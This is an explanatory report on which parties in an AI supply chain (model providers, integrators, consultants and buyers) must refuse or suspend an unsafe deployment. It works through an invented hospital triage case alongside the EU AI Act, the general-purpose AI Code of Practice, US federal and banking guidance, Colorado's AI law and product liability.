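# Who must refuse to deploy an unsafe AI system: duties and incentives of model providers, integrators, consultants and buyers

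## Who decides that an AI system goes into use, and what can each of them stop?

Deploying an AI system means putting it into real use, where its outputs affect people or property. It differs from model release, in which a company makes a trained model available to others without deciding how they will use it. Refusal can mean declining to supply, build, recommend, approve or switch on a system, or suspending one that is already running. It is often unclear who must refuse when a system is unsafe, because several organisations have usually handled it and each had some chance to stop it.

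Few organisations now build an AI system from end to end. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 makers of large models and searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. They found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or roughly 4,500 after excluding those that rarely appeared. The map omits private deals and best covers organisations close to the large model makers, so it is least complete around the hospitals, banks and agencies that use the systems.

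Four parties matter most for a deployment. A model provider trains a general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, and supplies it to others. An integrator combines a model with other parts to build a working system for a customer. A consultant sells advice on whether, what and how to deploy. The buyer uses the system in its own work. The affected people, whom the system acts on or makes decisions about, are usually not party to any of the contracts. Writers use different names for these parties. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" is often the integrator and the "deployer" is the buyer, while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), uses "deployer" for the firm between the model provider and the buyer.

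### An example: the triage assistant

In an invented case, a hospital network wants help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A consultant studies the options and recommends an assistant that uses a patient's symptoms and record to propose how soon a clinician should see them. A separate firm, the integrator, has built the assistant on a general-purpose model that it accesses over the internet from a model provider. Before go-live, when the assistant would enter regular use, the network runs a pilot. In one group of patients, the assistant ranks some people as able to wait when they need treatment at once.

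An average can hide a high miss rate in one group of patients. Suppose that the group accounts for a tenth of all emergencies, and that the assistant misses 20% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. The overall miss rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, which a busy committee might accept. Developers can also use an average to excuse individual errors, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. If tests lead everyone to expect 94% accuracy from a skin-cancer detector, its makers can call any single wrong answer expected. The researchers also note that it is hard to decide whether the whole group deserves an explanation, because it ran a higher risk, or only the patient whom the error hurt.

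The chain in this example is ordinary. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, describes one in which a voice-recognition company supplies the maker of a lung-cancer diagnostic tool, which sells to a National Health Service hospital, with the patient at the end. The paper argues that organisations like the hospital need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report problems back up the chain to whoever can fix them. In the triage case, the network's own staff see the pilot results first, and the integrator learns of them if the network passes them on. The model provider has no contract with the network and may not know that anyone uses its model to sort emergency patients.

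### What each party can refuse

| Party | What it decides | What it knows best | What it usually cannot see | Refusals open to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Whether to offer a model, to whom and on what terms | How it trained and tested the model | What customers' customers do with it | Withhold the model; turn down a customer or a use; cut off access |
| Integrator | Whether to take the job, which model to use, how to adapt it | Its own changes and tests | The provider's training choices; daily use after handover | Decline the contract; withhold delivery or sign-off; suspend a service it hosts |
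| Consultant | What to recommend | The buyer's aims and the products on offer | The inside of the model; often, anything after its engagement ends | Decline the engagement; withhold a recommendation or sign-off |
| Buyer | Whether, where and when to switch on | Its patients, staff, procedures and pilot results | Training, known faults, changes made upstream | Not buy; not switch on; suspend |

How much a model provider can stop depends on how it supplies the model. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone with a copy can keep running it. In most commercial supply, however, the customer's software sends each request to the provider's machines, and the provider keeps control of the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, found that providers use standard contracts to reserve the right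 to change, withdraw or cancel a service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through its use. They also found few checks, if any, on who the customers were or what they intended. Such a provider can cut off a customer but has little information about when it should. Cutting off the triage integrator might also stop everything else the integrator runs on the same model.

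Integrators handle the model and also know what the customer ordered. Reed and colleagues note that these firms adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. Changing suppliers also becomes harder over time. According to Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, moving to a different model can mean retraining, fresh evaluation and rebuilt software, and the dominant providers can impose terms that make downstream firms bear the risk.

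This literature barely mentions consultants. Hopkins, Klyman and their colleagues list six roles, from infrastructure companies to end users, and none of them is an adviser. Yet a consultant's recommendation often persuades a board to approve a purchase. If the consultant withholds its recommendation, the network can still go ahead, unless it has made the consultant's sign-off a condition of go-live.

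The hospital network, as the buyer, can stop the assistant's use at its own sites more completely than anyone else can. Nobody else can switch the assistant on in its emergency departments, and the network can refuse without proving what went wrong inside the model. But the network is made up of thousands of people, and it can refuse only if one of them has the power to say no. Patients have the least say. Someone who arrives with chest pain may not know that software has ranked them, and is badly placed to object.

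A single firm can hold several of these positions. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of its own chatbot. A consultant may also be the integrator, in which case advising against the system means advising against its own contract. Brown's survey includes systems that an organisation builds in-house, where any refusal has to come from colleagues. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, reports the philosopher Dennis Thompson's proposal to divide conflicting responsibilities among different bodies and add separate bodies for oversight.

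### Duty, authority, knowledge and incentive

Whether a party refuses to deploy an unsafe AI system depends on its duty to refuse, stop authority, knowledge and incentive, which discussions of "responsible AI" tend to conflate. A duty to refuse is a legal or professional obligation to withhold or stop the system; an obligation only to test, warn or report does not qualify. Stop authority is the power of an identifiable person or body to prevent or halt a deployment without anyone else's consent. Knowledge is awareness that the system is unsafe in this particular use. Incentive is what the party stands to gain or lose by stopping.

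In the triage case, the people who know about the problem may not be the ones who can stop deployment. A nurse who reviews the pilot may know about the missed emergencies but have no power over whether the system launches. The network's chief executive has that power but may have read only the 3.8% figure. The model provider could end the integrator's access today but has never heard of the hospital. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires one entity to have both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. Neither the nurse nor the executive meets that test alone, though together they have the required knowledge and control.

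Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines that ask them to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers often regarded such questions as outside their agency, capability or responsibility, which correspond fairly closely to authority, knowledge and duty. Because interviews record how people see their jobs, some engineers may have power they don't recognise. They still won't refuse to deploy a system if they think that decision belongs to someone else.

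### Gatekeepers

The law has long dealt with parties of this kind. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should penalise people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct, but who might have prevented it. Kraakman calls one form of this "gatekeeper liability", which applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The standard case is accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An auditor has no police powers, for example, but can hold up a share sale by refusing to sign the accounts.

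Kraakman did not think that everyone with a veto should have to use it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for compelling a gatekeeper to act, which in plainer words are these:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- They can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
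- Legal rules can get them to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper who must police clients strains its dealings with everyone else.

The conditions distinguish the parties fairly well in the case of the triage assistant. A consultant acting alone fails the reliability condition, because a network that wants the assistant can hire another adviser. A model provider's refusal is harder to get around, but the integrator could in time rebuild on a competitor's model, so the refusal may only delay deployment. The buyer's refusal is the only one that nobody can bypass in the buyer's own wards. The buyer can also detect the problem with the least further effort. A provider would have to investigate an enormous number of uses to find this one, whereas the network has already paid for the pilot and has the result. The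 integrator falls somewhere in between, since it is hard to replace late in a project and can repeat the pilot's analysis if the network shares the data.

Part of the theory fits the triage case badly because Kraakman wrote about wrongdoers, and this case may not have any. The network wants shorter queues, the integrator believes in its product, and nobody intended the error that causes the harm. A gatekeeper facing a fraud has to recognise dishonesty, but here it would have to judge whether a miss rate in one group is bad enough to hold back a tool that might help the other patients, and honest people will disagree about that.

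The kind of gatekeeping also affects what each party can stop. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds, and from chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. A model provider with a list of banned uses is a bouncer. It can apply a rule such as "no weapons", but enforcing "no triage tool that fails one patient group" takes a chaperone. The integrator and the consultant are the ones who know the client well enough to do that.

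Liability can also discourage a gatekeeper from monitoring. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an online service, escaped liability because the court saw it as a passive carrier of other people's words. Prodigy screened its message boards to keep them suitable for families, so the court treated it more strictly, as a publisher, and acknowledged that the company might prefer to become more passive in future. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996. Model providers could face the same incentive if monitoring how customers use a model made them liable for what they found.

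Experience with lawyers, banks and accountants gives further reason for caution. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the recognised flaws: gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongs, big transactions involve several gatekeepers who affect one another's conduct, and gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. AI consultants depend on clients in much the same way. Outside advisers on legal compliance have extra protection in American law. The doctrine of *in pari delicto*, under which a party that shared in a wrong cannot sue over it, blocks companies' negligence and contract claims against these advisers. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Shapira, 2024) calls on courts to rethink the doctrine for this reason.

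### Many hands and the accountability horizon

When several parties could each have stopped a harm, it is hard to say which should answer for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and a later paper by Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues restates her analysis at four levels. Inside a company, no single person is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished software depends on other software that may be unreliable, and hardware adds its own faults. The same problem recurs in machine learning, because a system may contain a pre-trained model that many people helped build.

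Hopkins, Klyman and their co-authors call the result a "nobody's fault" environment. The integrator can blame the provider's latest update for the missed emergencies, the provider can blame the integrator for using the model badly, and poor records make both claims hard to refute.

Researchers disagree about how hard this problem is to fix. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, and they attribute the barriers to how companies produce and use software. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that accountability is impossible in some arrangements because nobody in them can answer for the outcome. They reviewed 15 papers, re-read 27 interviews with AI professionals and drew up 20 diagnostic questions. They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions present.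 In one incident, the agent was the only actor that anyone could identify. This is good evidence that such arrangements exist, but OpenClaw, whose operator remained unknown, is very different from a hospital with contracts and a board. The two positions are also closer than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues allow that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. Naming one person who must approve go-live is such a change.

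Firms also struggle to assess risk because they can see only part of the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a given party cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little further. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party has enough knowledge of, or control over, both how a system was made and where it will be used to assess its risks reliably. Reed and colleagues add that some risks may be impossible to detect, even in principle, until components are combined. A supplier may keep a known fault confidential or not know it has created one, but a fault may also arise only when components that worked well separately interact. Microsoft, itself a large supplier, helped to fund both groups, though their findings are unfavourable to suppliers.

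*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea mathematically. It represents the chain as a directed graph, where each point *v* is a model or dataset and each arrow runs from a component to something made with it. A function *h<sub>v</sub>* describes how *v* is made from its direct inputs. If the makers of *v* can see only *m* steps back, any link between components further away is a hidden interaction. Suppose the triage integrator refines the model on records from two hospitals, and the model's original training data already included records from one of them. The assistant may then be overconfident about patients who resemble that hospital's, and the integrator has no reason to check for it.

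They also use the graph to define lost control. Control over *v* is dispersed if somebody within *m* steps upstream can make a change that no new choice of *h<sub>v</sub>* will undo. For example, the triage assistant's provider could update its model the week after the pilot, and no adjustment by the integrator could then restore the behaviour that the network tested. Any approval the network had given would apply to a system that no longer exists. Unless it ran a new pilot, the network could only accept the change, press for another model or switch the assistant off.

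Most of this work concerns blame and repair after a harm, but deciding not to deploy a system requires less information. To hold the triage assistant back, the network needs only the pilot result broken down by patient group and someone with the power to act on it. It does not need to know whether the fault lies in the training data, the integrator's adjustments or a combination of the two. Having many parties involved makes a harm hard to trace, but it also means that any party whose cooperation the deployment needs can stop it. The danger is that each party knows the others can refuse and relies on them to do so.

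*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from the software trade association BSA, divides companies into developers, integrators and deployers, and describes what each knows much as the academic critics do. Developers know how they made a model but generally lack information about how others use it. Integrators know what they changed. Deployers, the buyers in the triage case, understand the particular use but lack direct insight into the original training. BSA concludes that legislators should give each company only the responsibilities that fit its role. It considers the deployer generally best placed to check that a use matches the intended one, organise human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints.

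BSA's reasoning makes sense, because a duty protects people only if someone can carry it out. It also suits BSA, an association of software companies, because it moves much of the work of catching a bad deployment to its members' customers. Cobbe and colleagues start from nearly the same facts but warn that rules holding downstream firms accountable for design and development may shield the companies that control both. They also suggest that providers could learn more about what buyers intend through "know your customer" checks, which are common in finance, though only one or two steps down the chain. How much a provider knows about its customers is therefore partly its own choice. BSA's scheme gives consultants no role, and although it assigns the work of identifying and addressing risks, it does not say which company should refuse when the risk remains.

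## What do AI laws require each party to refuse or suspend?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act fills part of the gap in BSA's scheme. It forbids some companies to supply a system in certain circumstances and orders others to stop using one. It also imposes many duties to warn people and keep records, but a company can fulfill all of those while an unsafe system keeps running. The United States has no comparable statute, but a White House rule for federal agencies, guidance for banks and a new Colorado law each cover part of what the AI Act does.

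### Which systems the EU duties cover, and from when

The act reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify through its use, if the act lists that use as sensitive, as it does hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A system can also qualify if a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or medical device, needs an outside safety check and the AI is either that product or serves a safety function in it. The triage assistant from the hospital example has a listed use and may also be a medical device.

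These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have started. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation sets no express date for a system that falls into both categories, as the triage assistant might. On a plain reading, the earlier date would apply.

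Systems that reach the market before their compliance date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", which includes buyers as well as suppliers. A private hospital network using an assistant that went on sale in November 2027 would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to suspend it in 2028, although medical-device law might require that. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to launch before that date.

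The amendment moved machinery into the group of products, which includes cars and aircraft, to which the high-risk duties do not apply directly. If a factory distrusts the AI safety system on a press, any duty to stop it would have to come from machinery law. For the other regulated products, including medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it will limit because the product's own rules protect people at least as well. That power covers the suppliers' duties in Articles 17 to 25, but not the buyer's duty to suspend, which is in Article 26.

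The act's outright bans, set out in Article 5, already apply. They forbid companies to sell, switch on or use AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring, and most date from February 2025. On 2 December 2026 the EU added systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks the new rule if it intends that use, or if the use is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. In Kraakman's terms, these are rules for a bouncer. Because they ban kinds of use, they would not stop a triage tool that has a permitted use but misses emergencies in one group of patients.

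### What suppliers must withhold or withdraw

Under the act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name, which in the triage case is the integrator. An importer is an EU company that brings in a system bearing a foreign company's name. A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that supplies the system, such as a software reseller.

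| Party | Must refuse | Must stop | Must warn | Must document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (usually the integrator) | To market a system before it passes a conformity assessment | By correcting, withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system it has reason to think non-compliant | Distributors and buyers; authorities, if people are at risk | Design, tests and quality controls |
| Importer | To bring in a system it has sufficient reason to think non-compliant or falsified | No separate duty | The provider and authorities, if people are at risk | Certificates and instructions |
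| Distributor | To supply a system that it has reason to think non-compliant | By correcting, withdrawing or recalling the system, or ensuring that another company does | The provider or importer and authorities, if people are at risk | What authorities ask it to show |
| Buyer (the "deployer") | To use an unregistered system, if the buyer is a public body | By suspending use of a system that may endanger people | The provider or distributor and authorities; workers and people it makes decisions about | Logs, for at least six months; some buyers also assess effects on rights |
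| Consultant who only advises | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Many regulated products instead need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether products comply with EU law. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the product cannot go on the market. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device that needs such approval, the notified body will have to examine its AI as well.

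If a provider has reason to think a system it has put on the market is non-compliant, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". An integrator that believes in its product will usually prefer to correct it, and the article does not expressly require it to disable the system in the meantime. The revised Product Liability Directive separately governs compensation for people already hurt.

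A breach of the act's requirements triggers Article 20, and a breach is not quite the same as danger. The act sets no maximum miss rate, but it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable. The integrator could argue that an overall miss rate of 3.8% meets that standard. It would have more trouble defending the 20% rate in one group, because the act also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety. However, the integrator is the first to judge whether its own product complies.

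If importers or distributors have reason to think that a system breaks the rules, they may not supply it until someone has fixed it. Importers must first check that the provider has done the assessment and prepared the documents. Distributors have to act only on information they already hold. That limit is fair to a reseller that cannot see far up the supply chain, but it also gives resellers an incentive to stay passive, as Prodigy had, because those who ask few questions will seldom have to refuse a sale.

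### When the buyer must suspend

The buyer's duty to stop is the most direct in the act. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, if a buyer has reason to consider that using a system as instructed could endanger people, it must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and "shall suspend the use of that system". Danger means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose. The buyer need not identify a fault in the model or a breach by the integrator. The hospital network's pilot result, broken down by patient group, would probably be enough to trigger the duty. A buyer that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

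The wording is less clear about go-live, because it tells the buyer to suspend use but does not say that a buyer with a bad pilot result must not begin. It could be read to let the network lawfully switch on an assistant that it then had to suspend immediately, though a regulator would probably reject that reading. Still, the only general rule in Article 26 against starting to use a system applies to public bodies and concerns registration. They may not use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU's database. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images also need authorisation. They can request it up to 48 hours after starting, but must stop at once if the court or other authority refuses.

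Article 26 also does not specify what evidence the network needs before switching the assistant back on after a suspension, or who must agree.

Two other provisions concern the people who supervise the system. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that they can disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, or halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the buyer to give the job to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". These provisions would let a nurse overrule the assistant when it ranks a patient too low. They don't oblige her to halt it, and they don't prevent her managers from restarting it. The duty to suspend falls on the organisation as a whole, which can organise supervision as it likes. A nurse who sees one patient at a time is also unlikely to notice that the assistant misses a fifth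 of emergencies in one group, because that only shows up when someone counts the cases.

A buyer may also lack the technical evidence. Piernot and Jankov, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. They are discussing explanations given after a decision, for example to a rejected job applicant. Suspension requires less evidence, since "reason to consider" is a low threshold, but a buyer without logs broken down by patient group may never meet even that.

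### How an integrator or buyer becomes the provider

A company can acquire the provider's duties by changing a system. The European Commission's *Article 25* text gives three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can allocate the obligations differently in this case.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning broadly a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.
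- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An integrator that builds a triage product under its own name is a provider from the start, but a hospital might become one through this article. Suppose the hospital network has bought a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters, and an emergency department starts using it to rank patients. By changing the chatbot's purpose, the network has become the provider of a high-risk system. It must complete a conformity assessment before using the chatbot this way, so it now has a duty not to start, which Article 26 doesn't state. It will also have to prove that the system complies, even though it knows nothing about how the system was trained.

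The 2026 amendment is meant to deal with that ignorance. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, but it must cooperate with the new provider, disclose the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It can now be fined if it doesn't. However, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties and no right to the original provider's help.

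A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must instead make a written agreement with that system's provider, specifying the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The triage integrator could use the agreement to require notice before the model provider changes the model. But the article does not require the model provider to cut off an unsafe triage product, or even to ask how the product performs. It is unclear whether a company makes a "substantial modification" when it updates the model in another company's finished system, so the parties would benefit from settling that in the agreement.

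### Does a consultant who only advises have any duty?

Under the AI Act, a consultant who only advises almost certainly has no duty to refuse or suspend deployment. The act places its supply-chain duties on "operators": providers, product manufacturers, buyers, importers, distributors and the EU representatives of foreign providers. Recommending a system is neither supplying nor using it. The consultant would break none of the rules described so far by advising the hospital network to go ahead, even after seeing the missed emergencies in the pilot results.

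The closest wording is in Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in a high-risk system. A firm that tests the triage assistant or labels its training data might well supply such a service. A board presentation about which assistant to buy is harder to describe as "used or integrated in" the assistant. Even if the article covered that advice, it would only require an agreement to share information and help the provider comply.

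A consultant's duties change if it does more than advise. A consultant that resells the assistant is a distributor and must refuse to supply it if there is reason to think the assistant is non-compliant. One that sells the assistant under its own brand becomes the provider, though a contract may allocate the duties differently. The consultant's duties therefore depend on how it earns its money, even if its advice is the same in every case.

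The act does require one kind of intermediary to withdraw. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, and that representative must end the relationship and tell the authorities if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the act. This duty applies even if the representative has not built, sold or used the system. The act places no similar duty on consultants, but the rule for representatives is a precedent for one.

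### Makers of the largest models

Separate rules cover companies that make general-purpose models, with extra duties for models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", such as a loss of human control or help with making biological weapons. These rules have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Under Article 93 of the act, those measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

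The act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, but the clearest promise to withhold a model is in a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice commits signatories to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, under Measure 4.2, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, reduce the risks and reassess the model. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

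Each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable" but must justify them. Martino Lena objects that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions that come partly from the companies it supervises. A signatory must also send the Office a report explaining why it decided to proceed and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The code does not require the Office to approve a model before release.

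According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), companies that sign the code can rely on it to help demonstrate compliance, but the code "cannot discharge a duty". The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid across the EU.

Measure 8.1 of the code deals with who inside the company handles systemic risk. It names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure:

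| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or other independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the process, including conducting risk assessments | An executive who does not run that business, such as a chief risk officer |
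| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

None of the four includes a power to block a release. The chief risk officer comes closest because the role is independent of research and product development, but its job is to support and monitor. A refusal would delay the projects of the same executives who own the risk. A board can normally overrule its executives, but that power comes from company law and the company's own rules. Under Measure 4.2, the company will not proceed when the risk is unacceptable, but neither measure specifies who can enforce that against the head of research.

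The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how companies should interpret these provisions. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It offers a checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It interprets rules by their purpose as well as their wording, and follows the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. That method could support an argument for a veto, since a promise not to proceed has little practical effect if nobody can enforce it. But the wording of the measure does not require one, so a company could adopt the whole arrangement without giving anyone a veto.

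Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy "risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions, giving risk assessors enough independence and not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities. The last example overlaps with whistleblower law. These practices make it easier to object to a release, but not to prevent one.

### US federal agencies

The nearest American counterpart to the buyer's duty to suspend applies to federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A triage assistant in a veterans' hospital would almost certainly qualify. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices such as testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring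 and human oversight. An agency must discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet them.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary. Limited pilots can also proceed without following all of the practices.

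The waiver reverses the burden that the EU places on buyers. Article 26 lets the hospital network keep using the system until it has reason to suspect danger, whereas the memorandum requires a hospital that skipped the required testing to stop unless a named official signs a written justification for continuing. That makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. But the official works for the agency that wants the system, and "critical operations" could cover much of what a hospital does. The memorandum also binds vendors only through their contracts with agencies.

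### Bank models and "effective challenge"

American bank regulators have long asked banks to have independent experts question the mathematical models they use, for example to score loans. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026, calls this "effective challenge". It says the challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". This is more than the EU code expressly gives a chief risk officer, but it does not include a veto.

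The regulators' earlier guidance, from 2011, came closer to one by saying that control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models. The 2026 text has no equivalent sentence. It says that banks generally validate a model before first using it, but it allows earlier use for an urgent business need, in which case the bank should consider safeguards such as limits on use. It also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

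The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not a lending assistant built on a large language model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew that agency's earlier guidance on the same day, so banks can no longer rely on the older wording.

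The guidance does cover models bought from suppliers. A bank should validate such a model and monitor its results, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret. This leaves the buyer to question the product, as BSA would prefer.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the 2024 law would have required developers and buyers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and would have imposed annual impact assessments and risk management programmes. It contained no general order to stop, but a company that knowingly switched on a discriminatory system would have struggled to show reasonable care, so the duty of care might have worked as a duty to refuse in the worst cases.

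Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original Act was due to take effect on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

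The duties that remain are to warn, explain and keep records. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer must tell buyers a system's known limitations, when not to use it and any material updates. A buyer must notify people that it uses the system. If a decision goes against someone, the buyer must explain the system's role in it within 30 days and, on request, offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision. None of these duties requires the buyer to suspend the system, even after a reviewer overturns one of its results.

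Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summary. People can still sue over discrimination under older laws, and the new act sets out how courts divide the fault between developers and buyers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and buyers cannot shift responsibility for such claims by contract, and suggests that this may lead them to keep the risk controls that the legislature no longer requires. A company might therefore refuse to deploy a discriminatory system for fear of a lawsuit, even without an express duty to refuse.

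Model providers can stay outside the Colorado law much as they can avoid the EU's duty to cooperate. A company that makes a component is not a "developer" if somebody builds the component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. A general chatbot also falls outside the law if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A provider therefore has a legal reason to prohibit this use in its terms, but little reason under this law to find out whether customers comply.

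## When does product liability reach the model provider, the integrator or the buyer?

A company that no regulator has ordered to stop may still do so to avoid a lawsuit. Under tort law, a company may have to compensate people it wrongfully injures even if it had no contract with them, such as patients or job applicants who never dealt with the companies behind an AI system. Product liability, the part of tort law that covers injuries from defective products, usually takes effect after an injury and results in a payment. A few of its doctrines imply that a company should have refused to supply a product, but most require only a safer design or a better warning.

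### Defects, warnings and negligence

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The *Restatement* treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the lack of that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. It applies the same test to a failure to warn, asking whether reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk and whether their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, such as whether it tested and monitored the product with reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm from a defect however careful it was.

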